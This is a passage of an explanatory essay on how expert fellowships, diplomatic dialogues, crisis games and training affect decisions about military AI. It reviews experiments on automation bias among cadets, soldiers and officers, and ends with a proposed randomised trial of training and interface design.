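Something like that is now happening, though not as an experiment. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a formal programme of record, which normally brings steadier funding and wider use (CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) summarises the decision). Other headquarters will get the software without having spent years reporting problems to its developers. They will need their own engineers to take problems to, or at least a list of the failures the corps has already found.

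### A year in a legislature or ministry

Fellowships bring specialists into officials' workplaces. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973 and later began placing them in federal agencies too. TechCongress sent its first technologists to Congress in 2016. The State Department's Jefferson fellowship, started in 2003, brought in university professors for a year.

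In a typical placement, an outside organisation selects the fellow and pays a stipend, and a congressional office or agency then chooses whom to take. The fellow works there as an ordinary member of staff for about a year. She might read a draft bill that sets a single accuracy figure for every targeting system, and propose separate limits for missed targets and false alarms. A boot camp lecturer can explain why one figure is not enough, but won't be there when staff draft the clause. The fellow also learns why the bill has to be short and which committee will object to it.

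Whoever pays for a fellow may gain influence. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, funded largely by the foundation Open Philanthropy, had placed AI fellows in congressional offices working on AI rules. Critics thought this gave too much influence to a funder preoccupied with catastrophic risks from AI. Horizon replied that it did not tell fellows which policies to support, but an organisation can also shape advice by choosing whom to send. An office could guard against this by taking fellows from several programmes or by paying the specialist itself.

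Fellowship programmes can easily count their placements and list their former fellows' later jobs, but these records don't show whether a bill improved. If more offices ask for a fellow than can have one, a researcher could compare the AI clauses written in offices that got a fellow with those written in offices that asked but didn't get one.

### Technology executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. They joined a new unit, Detachment 201, as part-time senior advisers (U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025)). Two of them, Palantir's Shyam Sankar and Meta's Andrew Bosworth, were their companies' chief technology officers. Kevin Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew advised the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Three more executives followed in June 2026, from the internet company Cloudflare,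 the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and the founding team of Facebook's AI laboratory.

Critics point out that some of these executives' companies hold defence contracts worth billions of dollars, as The Next Web noted. An adviser might steer the Army towards his employer's products or learn what the Army plans to buy before competitors do.

The Army first responded that the executives would not make purchasing decisions. In 2026 it added that they must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), an official says that Sankar, whose company supplies Maven, may not deal with any programme or with AI as a reservist, but has been "very helpful on talent management".

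This is a serious safeguard, but it removes much of the reason for recruiting him, because the Army can't consult its own uniformed expert on military AI about that subject. Relaxing the rule would improve the technical advice the Army gets but worsen the conflict of interest. Recusal also does less to limit what an adviser hears, and a supplier who hears which skills the Army lacks can learn a good deal about what it will soon have to buy.

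Specialists who have left the industry, or who work at universities and hold no shares in suppliers, would be easier to use. They would know less about the newest products but could speak about all of them.

In *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*, the U.S. Army credits the first four executives with influencing important initiatives. The Army chose these advisers and designed the programme, so it has an interest in seeing them as influential. An outside assessor would want to see a decision that changed and a record of what the adviser had said beforehand.

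### Pugwash and the black boxes

Rival states have less reason to let each other's engineers work alongside their soldiers. During the Cold War, their scientists met unofficially instead. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries gathered in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, two years after Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear war. The Pugwash conferences were private, and participants spoke for themselves, not for their governments. A Soviet physicist could therefore explore an idea with an American without committing the Soviet government to it.

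One such idea was to monitor underground nuclear tests with sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which American and Soviet scientists proposed at a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, which might be earthquakes or underground explosions, but the Soviet government regarded frequent visits as spying. The black boxes would record tremors on each side's territory and reduce the need for visits.

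That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where explosions could be mistaken for earthquakes.

The black boxes are a rare case in which an idea can be traced from an unofficial meeting to a leader's offer within months. The scientists may have influenced the offer, although Soviet participants needed official permission to attend and could have been testing a proposal that Moscow already liked. Seismologists' expertise could reduce the number of inspections that a treaty needed, but it could not settle whether the last few were necessary, because that depended on how much risk each government would accept.

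### Two glossaries for one conversation

Diplomats call talks between people outside government Track II, and talks that mix them with officials Track 1.5. In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track II dialogue on AI and security. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

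The participants soon found that they lacked common definitions, which made it hard to understand each other's views precisely (Brookings, 2025). Each team therefore wrote its own parallel glossary, and they published the first versions in August 2024. When they met in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 more terms about AI risks, and each side then defined nine of them (Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)*, 2025). Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the purpose was to understand why the definitions differ as well as to agree on them.

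The entries below are shortened from Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and engages targets without further intervention once activated, even if an operator can override it | Either "acceptable" or "unacceptable"; the unacceptable kind is lethal, has no human control during the whole mission, can't be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways people can't predict |
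| Meaningful human control | Operators decide consciously, know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and have proper training on a tested weapon | A person confirms at critical points, such as verifying the target and just before the strike |
| Transparency | How much information people can get about a system they interact with | People can understand how a system decides, but openness must not harm national interests |

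Suppose a drone chooses and attacks its own targets but has a recall button. It is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it isn't "unacceptable" under the Chinese one, which requires five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon. A treaty that banned only weapons with all five features would allow the drone, so a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding a recall button. An American delegate who hears that China supports a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons needs to know this before welcoming the news.

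The Chinese and American glossary entries on human control differ, and the difference affects training. An officer who clicks "confirm" at each stage without knowing the system's error rates satisfies the Chinese wording but not the American, which requires both information and training. However, the Chinese team notes that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term, and US policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. Neither glossary binds a government, although the Chinese list of five features comes from a paper that China submitted to the UN talks in 2022.

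### Did the governments use any of it?

David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has taken part in the dialogue for seven years, says governments can disown ideas they dislike and adopt those they find useful. He adds in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions of their own.

The early record is poor. American and Chinese experts had been talking for more than four years when officials from the two countries held their first formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The scholars shared an understanding of terms, but the officials still arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls the meeting "shambolic" for that reason, while Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua remembers it as a cautious but meaningful step.

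Events in 2026 were more encouraging. Shortly before President Trump visited Beijing in May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, another participant, called for stronger channels of communication about major AI incidents. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). This may be a coincidence, since hotlines are an old idea and officials could have thought of this one without help. A draft or memo passed from the participants to a ministry would be much stronger evidence of influence than the order of events.

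The dialogues may also connect the wrong people. According to an article in China-US Focus, most participants in recent Track II talks on AI came from foreign policy or the military, and few were technical experts or company representatives. Pugwash included physicists who could say what a seismic station would detect, but a former diplomat can't say what a proposed method of inspecting a neural network would detect.

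### UNIDIR's roundtable and conference

UNIDIR has tried to involve industry more. In March 2024, it launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics with Microsoft in Bellagio, Italy. Most people at the first meeting came from companies and research, and a few represented governments (UNIDIR's *Governance of artificial intelligence in the military domain*). Members now include staff of Microsoft and Hitachi, officials from the defence ministries of Kenya and Singapore, and scholars from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Russia's Diplomatic Academy, according to UNIDIR's *RAISE*. Some other members prefer not to be listed publicly. The members chose six themes to work on, including data practices and building trust.

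The roundtable led to an annual conference. The second took place in Geneva on 18 and 19 June 2026, directly after the UN's informal exchanges on military AI, so diplomats could stay on for it. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) sets out a first day on technology and a second on governance. The opening sessions, called "Technology 101", included half an hour on the word "bias". An engineer may use the word for any systematic error, such as a sensor reading two degrees too high, while a diplomat is more likely to think of unfair treatment. Palantir gave a demonstration, and Edelman and Xiao discussed norms for the United States and China on the same stage.

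The conference's first day had more than twenty items, many of them five-minute talks. Delegates could find out whom to ask about testing or procurement, but lunch was the only time to ask them. This format suits a conference meant to introduce people, but it is a poor way to teach them to judge a test report.

UNIDIR's *A landmark forum for AI governance in security and defence* reports nearly 500 participants in 2025. For 2026, UNIDIR says the conference "reached over 320,000 people", a figure that presumably includes many who only came across it online. The 2025 conference took place shortly before states had to send the Secretary-General their views on military AI. Researchers could easily get a better measure by comparing the submissions of states that attended with those of similar states that didn't, and looking for arguments that speakers had made in Geneva.

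### Playing through a crisis

In a crisis game, people take the roles of decision-makers and respond to an invented emergency. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) used one to compare national-security experts with language models. The game is set in 2026, during a confrontation between the United States and China. Players advise the President as members of the National Security Council. They receive a scripted briefing, background reading on military capabilities and a plan listing possible responses. They have to protect American service members, limit damage to an aircraft carrier group and avoid escalation.

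In each of the game's two moves, the players state the outcome they want and choose from a set of actions. In the first move, they also write rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon, deciding when it may fire and who has to approve.

An invented first move shows how this could bring out different kinds of knowledge. Chinese vessels are approaching the carrier. A diplomat wants the weapon switched off because an accidental shot could start a war. A naval officer wants it to fire automatically at anything within ten kilometres because a crew might react too late. An engineer asks how often the weapon mistakes a fishing boat for a military vessel, and whether anyone has tested it in crowded waters. The team decides that the captain must approve every shot unless the carrier is already under attack. On the second move, the crisis enters its next stage and the players choose again.

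The organisers found that the experts and the models broadly agreed on strategy but differed considerably in the actions they chose. This finding does not show whether the players learned anything from the game. They filled in questionnaires before and after it, but the questions covered expertise, age, gender and education.

In another game, the International Crisis War Game, teams with nuclear and cyber expertise act as the cabinet of a fictional country for three hours. The organisers change selected facts between teams and compare how they treat nuclear weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues, reports on 580 players. Teams that learned of a weakness in their own nuclear command network did not rush to strike first, although some moved towards automating or delegating the launch. Teams that had a cyber weapon against the rival's network planned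 more aggressive attacks.

In this design, a team's actions in the first round do not change the second, so every team faces the same problem and the organisers can compare them. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes the choice as a trade-off between useful data, realism and the players' engagement. But in a real crisis the other side responds, and players who never see a response may learn little about the effects of their decisions.

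Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe a game intended to prepare AI developers and policy professionals for future problems. They tested it at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants and called role-play "promising" based on preliminary findings. In later versions, teams play governments and AI companies competing to build very powerful AI. Facilitators noticed that players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them.

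RAND has run the most games of this kind. Its "Day After AGI" exercises concern artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental tasks. In each, players face a crisis, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads them in discussing what it means and what to recommend (Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Girven, writing for RAND's project, counted 52 two-hour runs and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per run. RAND has since run hundreds of these games.

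In 2026 RAND Europe and its partners, including Britain's AI Security Institute, ran this kind of table-top exercise in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played members of the Cabinet. Playing a minister can teach officials who brief ministers which facts a minister will ask for first. But the ministers themselves, who would take the decisions in a real emergency, did not practise.

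Players' reports are weak evidence of what they learned. People who give up an afternoon for a game expect to benefit from it, and they can easily mistake an engaging session for an instructive one. They also can't tell which parts of the game are facts about the world and which are the designer's choices. If investigators in the script identify the attacker within a day, every player may leave believing that attribution is quick. They would then report having learned something, even though the game had left them worse prepared. Facilitators' observations have a related weakness when the facilitators themselves decide whether an agreement holds or a secret project succeeds.

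Organisers could find out more by asking each player to mark up a short crisis plan before the game and a different one a month later, with the same number of planted mistakes in each. A second group would mark up the same two plans but spend two hours reading the briefing papers instead of playing. If the readers found as many mistakes as the players, the ministry could use the briefing papers alone and save the cost of the game.

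## Does training change the decisions people make?

Researchers have measured how soldiers, cadets and members of the public respond to AI advice in military tasks. They have mostly compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, or different kinds of advice. Hardly anyone has trained one group, left a similar group untrained and compared their decisions.

### A second opinion on ten aircraft

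*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how well 9,000 adults in nine countries could tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with part of the picture hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could keep their first answer or switch. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested.

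Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, using a short quiz, programming and other experience, and how much the person had heard about AI. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20 per cent at the lowest score to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the highest score. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. In their view, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and experts strike a balance. If they are right, a short course could do harm by teaching officers who know nothing about AI just enough to make them rely on it too much.

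The curve only weakly supports that worry. Switching isn't necessarily an error, because the experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right, and a person who switched often may have corrected many of her own mistakes. The 16 per cent is the model's estimate for a perfect score, which nobody reached. The peak is near 0.2 in the plain averages but around 0.4 in the model that adjusts for age, education and other traits. A course designer can't tell from the curve how much teaching would be too little.

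Another result is more encouraging, because it concerns accuracy. When people who had done badly in the practice rounds switched answers after AI advice, the switch corrected a wrong answer about half the time for those with little AI background and nearly 70 per cent of the time for those with the most. But Horowitz and Kahn questioned each person only once, so they can't show that learning about AI caused the difference. People who can program may just be better at comparing shapes.

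### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of extra credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which everyone could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

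| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice rounds only (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often bad advice misled people, because they are shares of all rounds, including those with good advice. The last row is the better measure, and it also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the margins of error (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public) do not overlap.

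Kahn and colleagues call the failures to switch after right advice algorithm aversion, and conclude that cadets were as averse as everyone else. The numbers don't support this well. If about half of the 516 rounds had right advice, cadets kept their first answer in nearly nine out of ten of those. They can hardly have rejected that much good advice. More likely, many had already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to switch when the AI agreed. Five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice in four out of nine, would give about 524 rounds with advice, so the 516 seem to include rounds in which cadet and AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. To measure aversion, they would have to count only the rounds in which the AI contradicted a wrong answer.

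### Was it the training?

The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public, but the difference may not be due to their training. The academy selects its students, and the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were 72 per cent men, against 43 per cent in the comparison group, and they studied at one American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries.

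The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues think this gap matters little, because telling aircraft apart does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but how people respond to the advice may depend on such knowledge, and by 2025 many people the cadets' age had used a chatbot and caught it in a mistake.

The evidence doesn't show that lessons about AI explained the cadets' better judgement. The cadets had a much higher average score for AI background (0.41 against 0.25), and 14 per cent of them answered both quiz questions correctly, which almost nobody had done in the original survey. But once Kahn and colleagues had allowed for which group a person belonged to, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. Two quiz questions are a crude test of knowledge, so this doesn't rule out an effect. The cadets also switched far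 less than the public, even though their average score was close to the peak of the adjusted curve from the earlier survey, where people should have switched most.

The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to accept advice from any source. Practice scores did not predict errors in the adjusted comparison either, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

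Motivation may explain part of the difference, since a future officer may examine a hostile aircraft more carefully than a student in Sweden who wants to finish a questionnaire. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine paid online workers to do tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies without such evidence, specialists did tasks from their own work.

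Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description hardly affected the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence. Trusting tested systems more is sensible because testing usually makes a system more reliable, but it did not help the cadets in this experiment, where the "extensively tested" advisers were no more likely to be right than the others. An officer also has to ask where the testing took place.

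Horowitz was more cautious about the result than the headline of Defense One's article, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). He told Defense One that the finding suggests training against automation bias "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the armed forces.

The experiment may also make both groups look better than they would be at work. Everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer using the targeting aid sees the box at once. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its review of research on people that deciding first reduces over-reliance. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, such as overlooking a launcher because the software had not marked it.

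### Israeli soldiers and Australian cadets

Experiments elsewhere have found more distrust of AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

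The participants were wrong to approve fewer strikes only if the system was at least as reliable as the officers. The explanations closed the gap and, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026), led to more thoughtful evaluations. But their value also depends on the system's reliability, because an explanation that makes people more willing to approve lawful strikes might also make them more willing to approve a strike on a school with an outdated label. To find out, the researchers would have to include recommendations they knew to be wrong and count how many people approved them.

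The result also seems to contradict accounts of the war in Gaza. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed to reports that operators approved targets suggested by the Israeli system Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence in a target that human commanders had agreed to accept. The result and the reports could both be true. A soldier may hesitate over an AI recommendation in an experiment but approve it quickly at work, where a commander has already decided how much uncertainty is acceptable and more targets are waiting. Training that soldier would change little if the commander's rule stayed the same.

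In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether labels on a screen affect the decision to shoot. They showed 81 trainee officers 12 short films each of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. Each trainee controlled a remote weapon with a mouse and was allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films had labels like those from image-recognition software, and these labels were sometimes wrong. The other films had no labels.

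The labels made no statistically significant difference to trainees' decisions, even when they were correct. With only 81 trainees, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In one of the two series of films, trainees were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, meaning they shot people who posed no threat.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that they may have contributed to this result by telling the trainees that labels could be wrong. This warning resembles a very short course on automation bias. If it worked as they suspect, it taught the trainees to ignore good labels along with bad ones. The experiment can't confirm this because every group received the warning. Instructors who warn only about automation bias should still worry that it could have the same effect on their trainees.

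The three military experiments had different results partly because they used different tasks. West Point cadets treated AI and human advisers almost the same when sorting pictures of aircraft. The Israeli participants preferred human advice when civilians might die, and the Australian participants could watch the stranger for themselves.

### Officers who support systems they distrust

Senior officers approve systems that others will use, so their opinions matter. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Navy war colleges. He randomly assigned them to read about different uses of AI and asked them to rate their trust and support from one to five. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports that trust was 18.8 per cent lower than in a baseline group when AI made strategic decisions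 under machine oversight, and 10.5 per cent lower when people oversaw the AI. For battlefield decisions under machine oversight, support was about 6.5 per cent above the baseline, and officers supported the system significantly more than they trusted it.

Lushenko calls this misalignment a serious problem because officers may feel obliged to adopt ways of fighting that they don't believe in. It would be serious if a general approved the targeting aid while expecting it to fail, without saying so. But an officer can reasonably support buying a system and still want people to check its output. That is the correct attitude towards a detector whose alarms are right 19 per cent of the time. The survey can't distinguish the two cases because it asked for opinions and did not observe anyone using a system.

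Some other findings suggest what a course should discuss. Officers who thought that rivals' adoption of AI forced the United States to follow tended to trust AI more. A rival's purchase may be a reason to buy a system, but it isn't evidence of how often the system is wrong. Officers with more education trusted AI less, which Lushenko attributes to a better grasp of its limits. Whether their lower trust was more justified depends on how accurate a particular system is, and the survey had no such system to compare it with. The officers were also a convenience sample, so they don't represent the armed forces as a whole.

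In the same month, Lushenko ran a second experiment at the two colleges, varying several features of an AI system at once, which he published as *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). His earlier article had already reported that officers' trust depended on precision, human oversight, a non-lethal purpose, the protection of civilians and soldiers, and regulation, especially international regulation. Some of these features make a system more acceptable without making it more accurate. For example, a treaty on targeting software might raise officers' trust in a detector that had not improved.

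### Do AI literacy tests measure anything useful?

Armed forces will probably use a test to judge whether a course worked, but Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* that a badly chosen test can be misleading. They worked on a six-week US Navy programme at Carnegie Mellon University that taught people to operate and maintain robots. Six of its units, designed for users of AI, covered subjects such as data quality, bias and how to tell when a system is failing. Two classes of 13 took the programme, in 2024 and 2025.

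The trainees did significantly better on short quizzes after each unit than before it, but their scores on a general test of AI literacy did not rise significantly. For the first class, the researchers used nearly all of an existing test designed for university students. Some of its questions were out of date, including one that assumed machines could not understand irony, and others asked for academic knowledge, such as which research field is also a branch of AI. The researchers replaced more than half of the questions for the second class but again found no significant gain. On questions about handling data, trainees scored worse after the course, perhaps because it taught the skills without the vocabulary.

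The second class also took part in a competition with practical tasks, alongside five intelligence specialists who had not taken the training. One task was a multiple-choice paper with naval scenarios. In one question, a model predicts failures of aircraft landing gear, but many of the engineers' reports used to check it say only "mechanical issue". Contestants had to recognise that vague labels would make it hard for the model to learn. The table shows how closely each written test correlated with the other tasks. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

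| Practical task | General literacy test | Scenario test |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one's decisions in writing | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Choosing and labelling images to train a detector | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collecting and organising a set of images | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The scenario test predicted two of the three tasks better. These correlations come from only ten people, so another class could produce quite different ones. Bogart and colleagues gave the scenario test only once, after the training, so they can't say whether the course improved anyone's score. They also don't know whether the scenario test worked better because of its naval setting or because it asked people to solve a problem instead of recalling a fact. If the setting is the reason, an army would have to pay for separate tests for its gunners, buyers and lawyers.

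The tasks involved preparing data and training a detector, which few officers will ever do. Participants never had to decide whether to believe an alarm. Still, the study gives a good reason to distrust a certificate awarded for knowing definitions.

### What the studies have in common

| Study | People | What the researchers varied at random | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | The adviser, its description and whether it was right | Most switching at a middling AI background |
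| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | The same | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | The source of the targeting information | Fewer approvals for AI, but no gap with more detail |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Right, wrong or no labels | No clear effect |
| Lushenko | Officers at two US war colleges | The use of AI and who oversees it | Support can exceed trust |
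| Bogart and colleagues | 26 trainees, five specialists in the competition | Nothing | Better quiz scores, no gain in general AI literacy |

The researchers varied the advice, the adviser or the scenario, but none of them randomly assigned people to training. Only Bogart and colleagues studied an actual course, and they didn't give the literacy test twice to an untrained group for comparison. The studies are good evidence that trust changes with the task and the information on the screen, but they can't show how much a course changes it.

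The participants were also nearly all users or potential users of AI. None of the experiments tested whether training helps a procurement official write a better contract or a diplomat spot an unverifiable clause, or whether studying the law of war helps an engineer build a better display.

### A course or a better screen?

The evidence for better interfaces is stronger than the evidence for training, partly because interfaces are easier to study. A researcher can test two versions of a screen on two randomly assigned groups in an afternoon, while studying a course takes days and requires an army's cooperation.

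The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In the targeting aid, accepting a box might take one click while rejecting it requires a typed reason. Officers at the end of a shift will then accept more false alarms, whatever they learned on a course. The supplier could fix this by making both choices equally easy.

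Asking people to decide before they see the advice takes more time. It also doesn't suit a detector that searches 10,000 vehicles, because the officer would have to look at all of them first. A compromise is to show her each flagged picture without its score, ask whether she sees a launcher, and only then reveal the score. This would add a few seconds per alarm and give the army a record of how often her answer differs from the software's.

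According to *Trusting the Tool*, an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, an officer can check an outline around a suspected launch tube in an image in a second, but a page of statistics about the model takes much longer, and its length may impress an officer who has no time to read it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti which found that both simplistic and very demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

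A course could teach officers what usually fools the detector, which a screen can't do. An officer who knows this can use the outline to look for those errors, while one who doesn't may just find the outline reassuring. She can also apply that knowledge to the next system, whereas a well-designed screen helps only the people who use it. Since somebody has to ask for the better screen, training procurement officials and engineers might improve more decisions than training every operator, though no experiment has tested this.

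An improved screen stays in place when officers forget their training or change posts. It reaches every user with the next update, including those who missed the course. If the screen shows the detector's error rate for the terrain in view, the officer no longer has to remember the figure from a lecture.

Neither approach gets easier as the software improves. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who rarely see a mistake stop looking for one. Airports deal with this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays their staff examine. An army could similarly plant false alarms during exercises and tell officers afterwards which ones they had missed. That would combine training with a change to the software and also measure the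 unit's performance.

Organisers need to take particular care when evaluating courses taught with chatbots. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who received fluent help from a language model felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. Participants in such courses could therefore give the highest satisfaction ratings to the version that teaches worst.

### A trial that could settle the question

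Random assignment is practical in this field. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 participants to do an analysis task with or without access to an AI tool. A trial of training could use existing methods, but would need more people and a longer follow-up.

The army would first choose a system its officers will soon receive, such as the detector of rocket launchers, and measure its errors over desert and forest. It would then pick half of the officers by lottery to spend a day practising on the system and learning its typical false alarms. The other half would spend the day on unrelated training and take the course after the trial. Within each group, a second lottery would decide which half used the supplier's ordinary screen and which half used an improved one. The improved screen would show the error rate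 for the terrain and the date of the latest image, and its accept and reject buttons would be equally easy to use. The trial would compare the effects of training and interface design and show whether they work better together.

Every officer would judge 100 alarms, 20 of them correct, under time pressure. The examiners would count accepted false alarms and rejected correct alarms separately, as a good examination for operators does. They would also include some footage in which the detector had missed a launcher and raised no alarm, to catch errors of omission.

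Comparing terrains would be the best test of calibrated trust. Trained officers should accept more alarms over desert and fewer over forest. A course that made them accept fewer over both would have made them suspicious of alarms in general, as the warning to the Australian trainees may have done.

The number of officers needed depends on how small an effect the army wants to detect. Suppose untrained officers make one of these errors in 18 per cent of the cases where it is possible, about the rate at which the public followed wrong advice, and the army would consider a fall to 14 per cent worthwhile. If officers differ moderately from one another (a correlation of 0.2 between the answers of the same person), the trial needs roughly 320 trained and 320 untrained officers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. The same 640 officers would also be enough to compare the screens. To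 test whether training reduces errors by four percentage points more with one screen than with the other, the army would need about four times as many. The Israeli team recruited 2,015 people, so even the larger trial is feasible for a large force.

Six months later, the examiners would test everyone again, using a new version of the detector with different error rates. If the trained officers still did better, they would have learned a method. If they relied on the old figures, the army would have to repeat the course with every update. A third group that heard a general lecture on AI would show whether practice on the actual system is worth its higher cost.

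A similar trial is possible with officials. In Pakistan, economists randomly assigned deputy ministers to training in econometrics, the statistical methods for telling cause from coincidence. Those who were trained gave more weight to evidence from randomised trials when choosing policies. A defence ministry could run a smaller trial by randomly assigning half its buyers to a course on test results and contract terms. A month later, all the buyers would receive the same fictional offer for a targeting aid, with an accuracy figure of 94 per cent, no test results from forests and no right to repeat the tests after an update. Assessors who didn't know who had taken the course would count how many of these problems each buyer raised before agreeing to sign.
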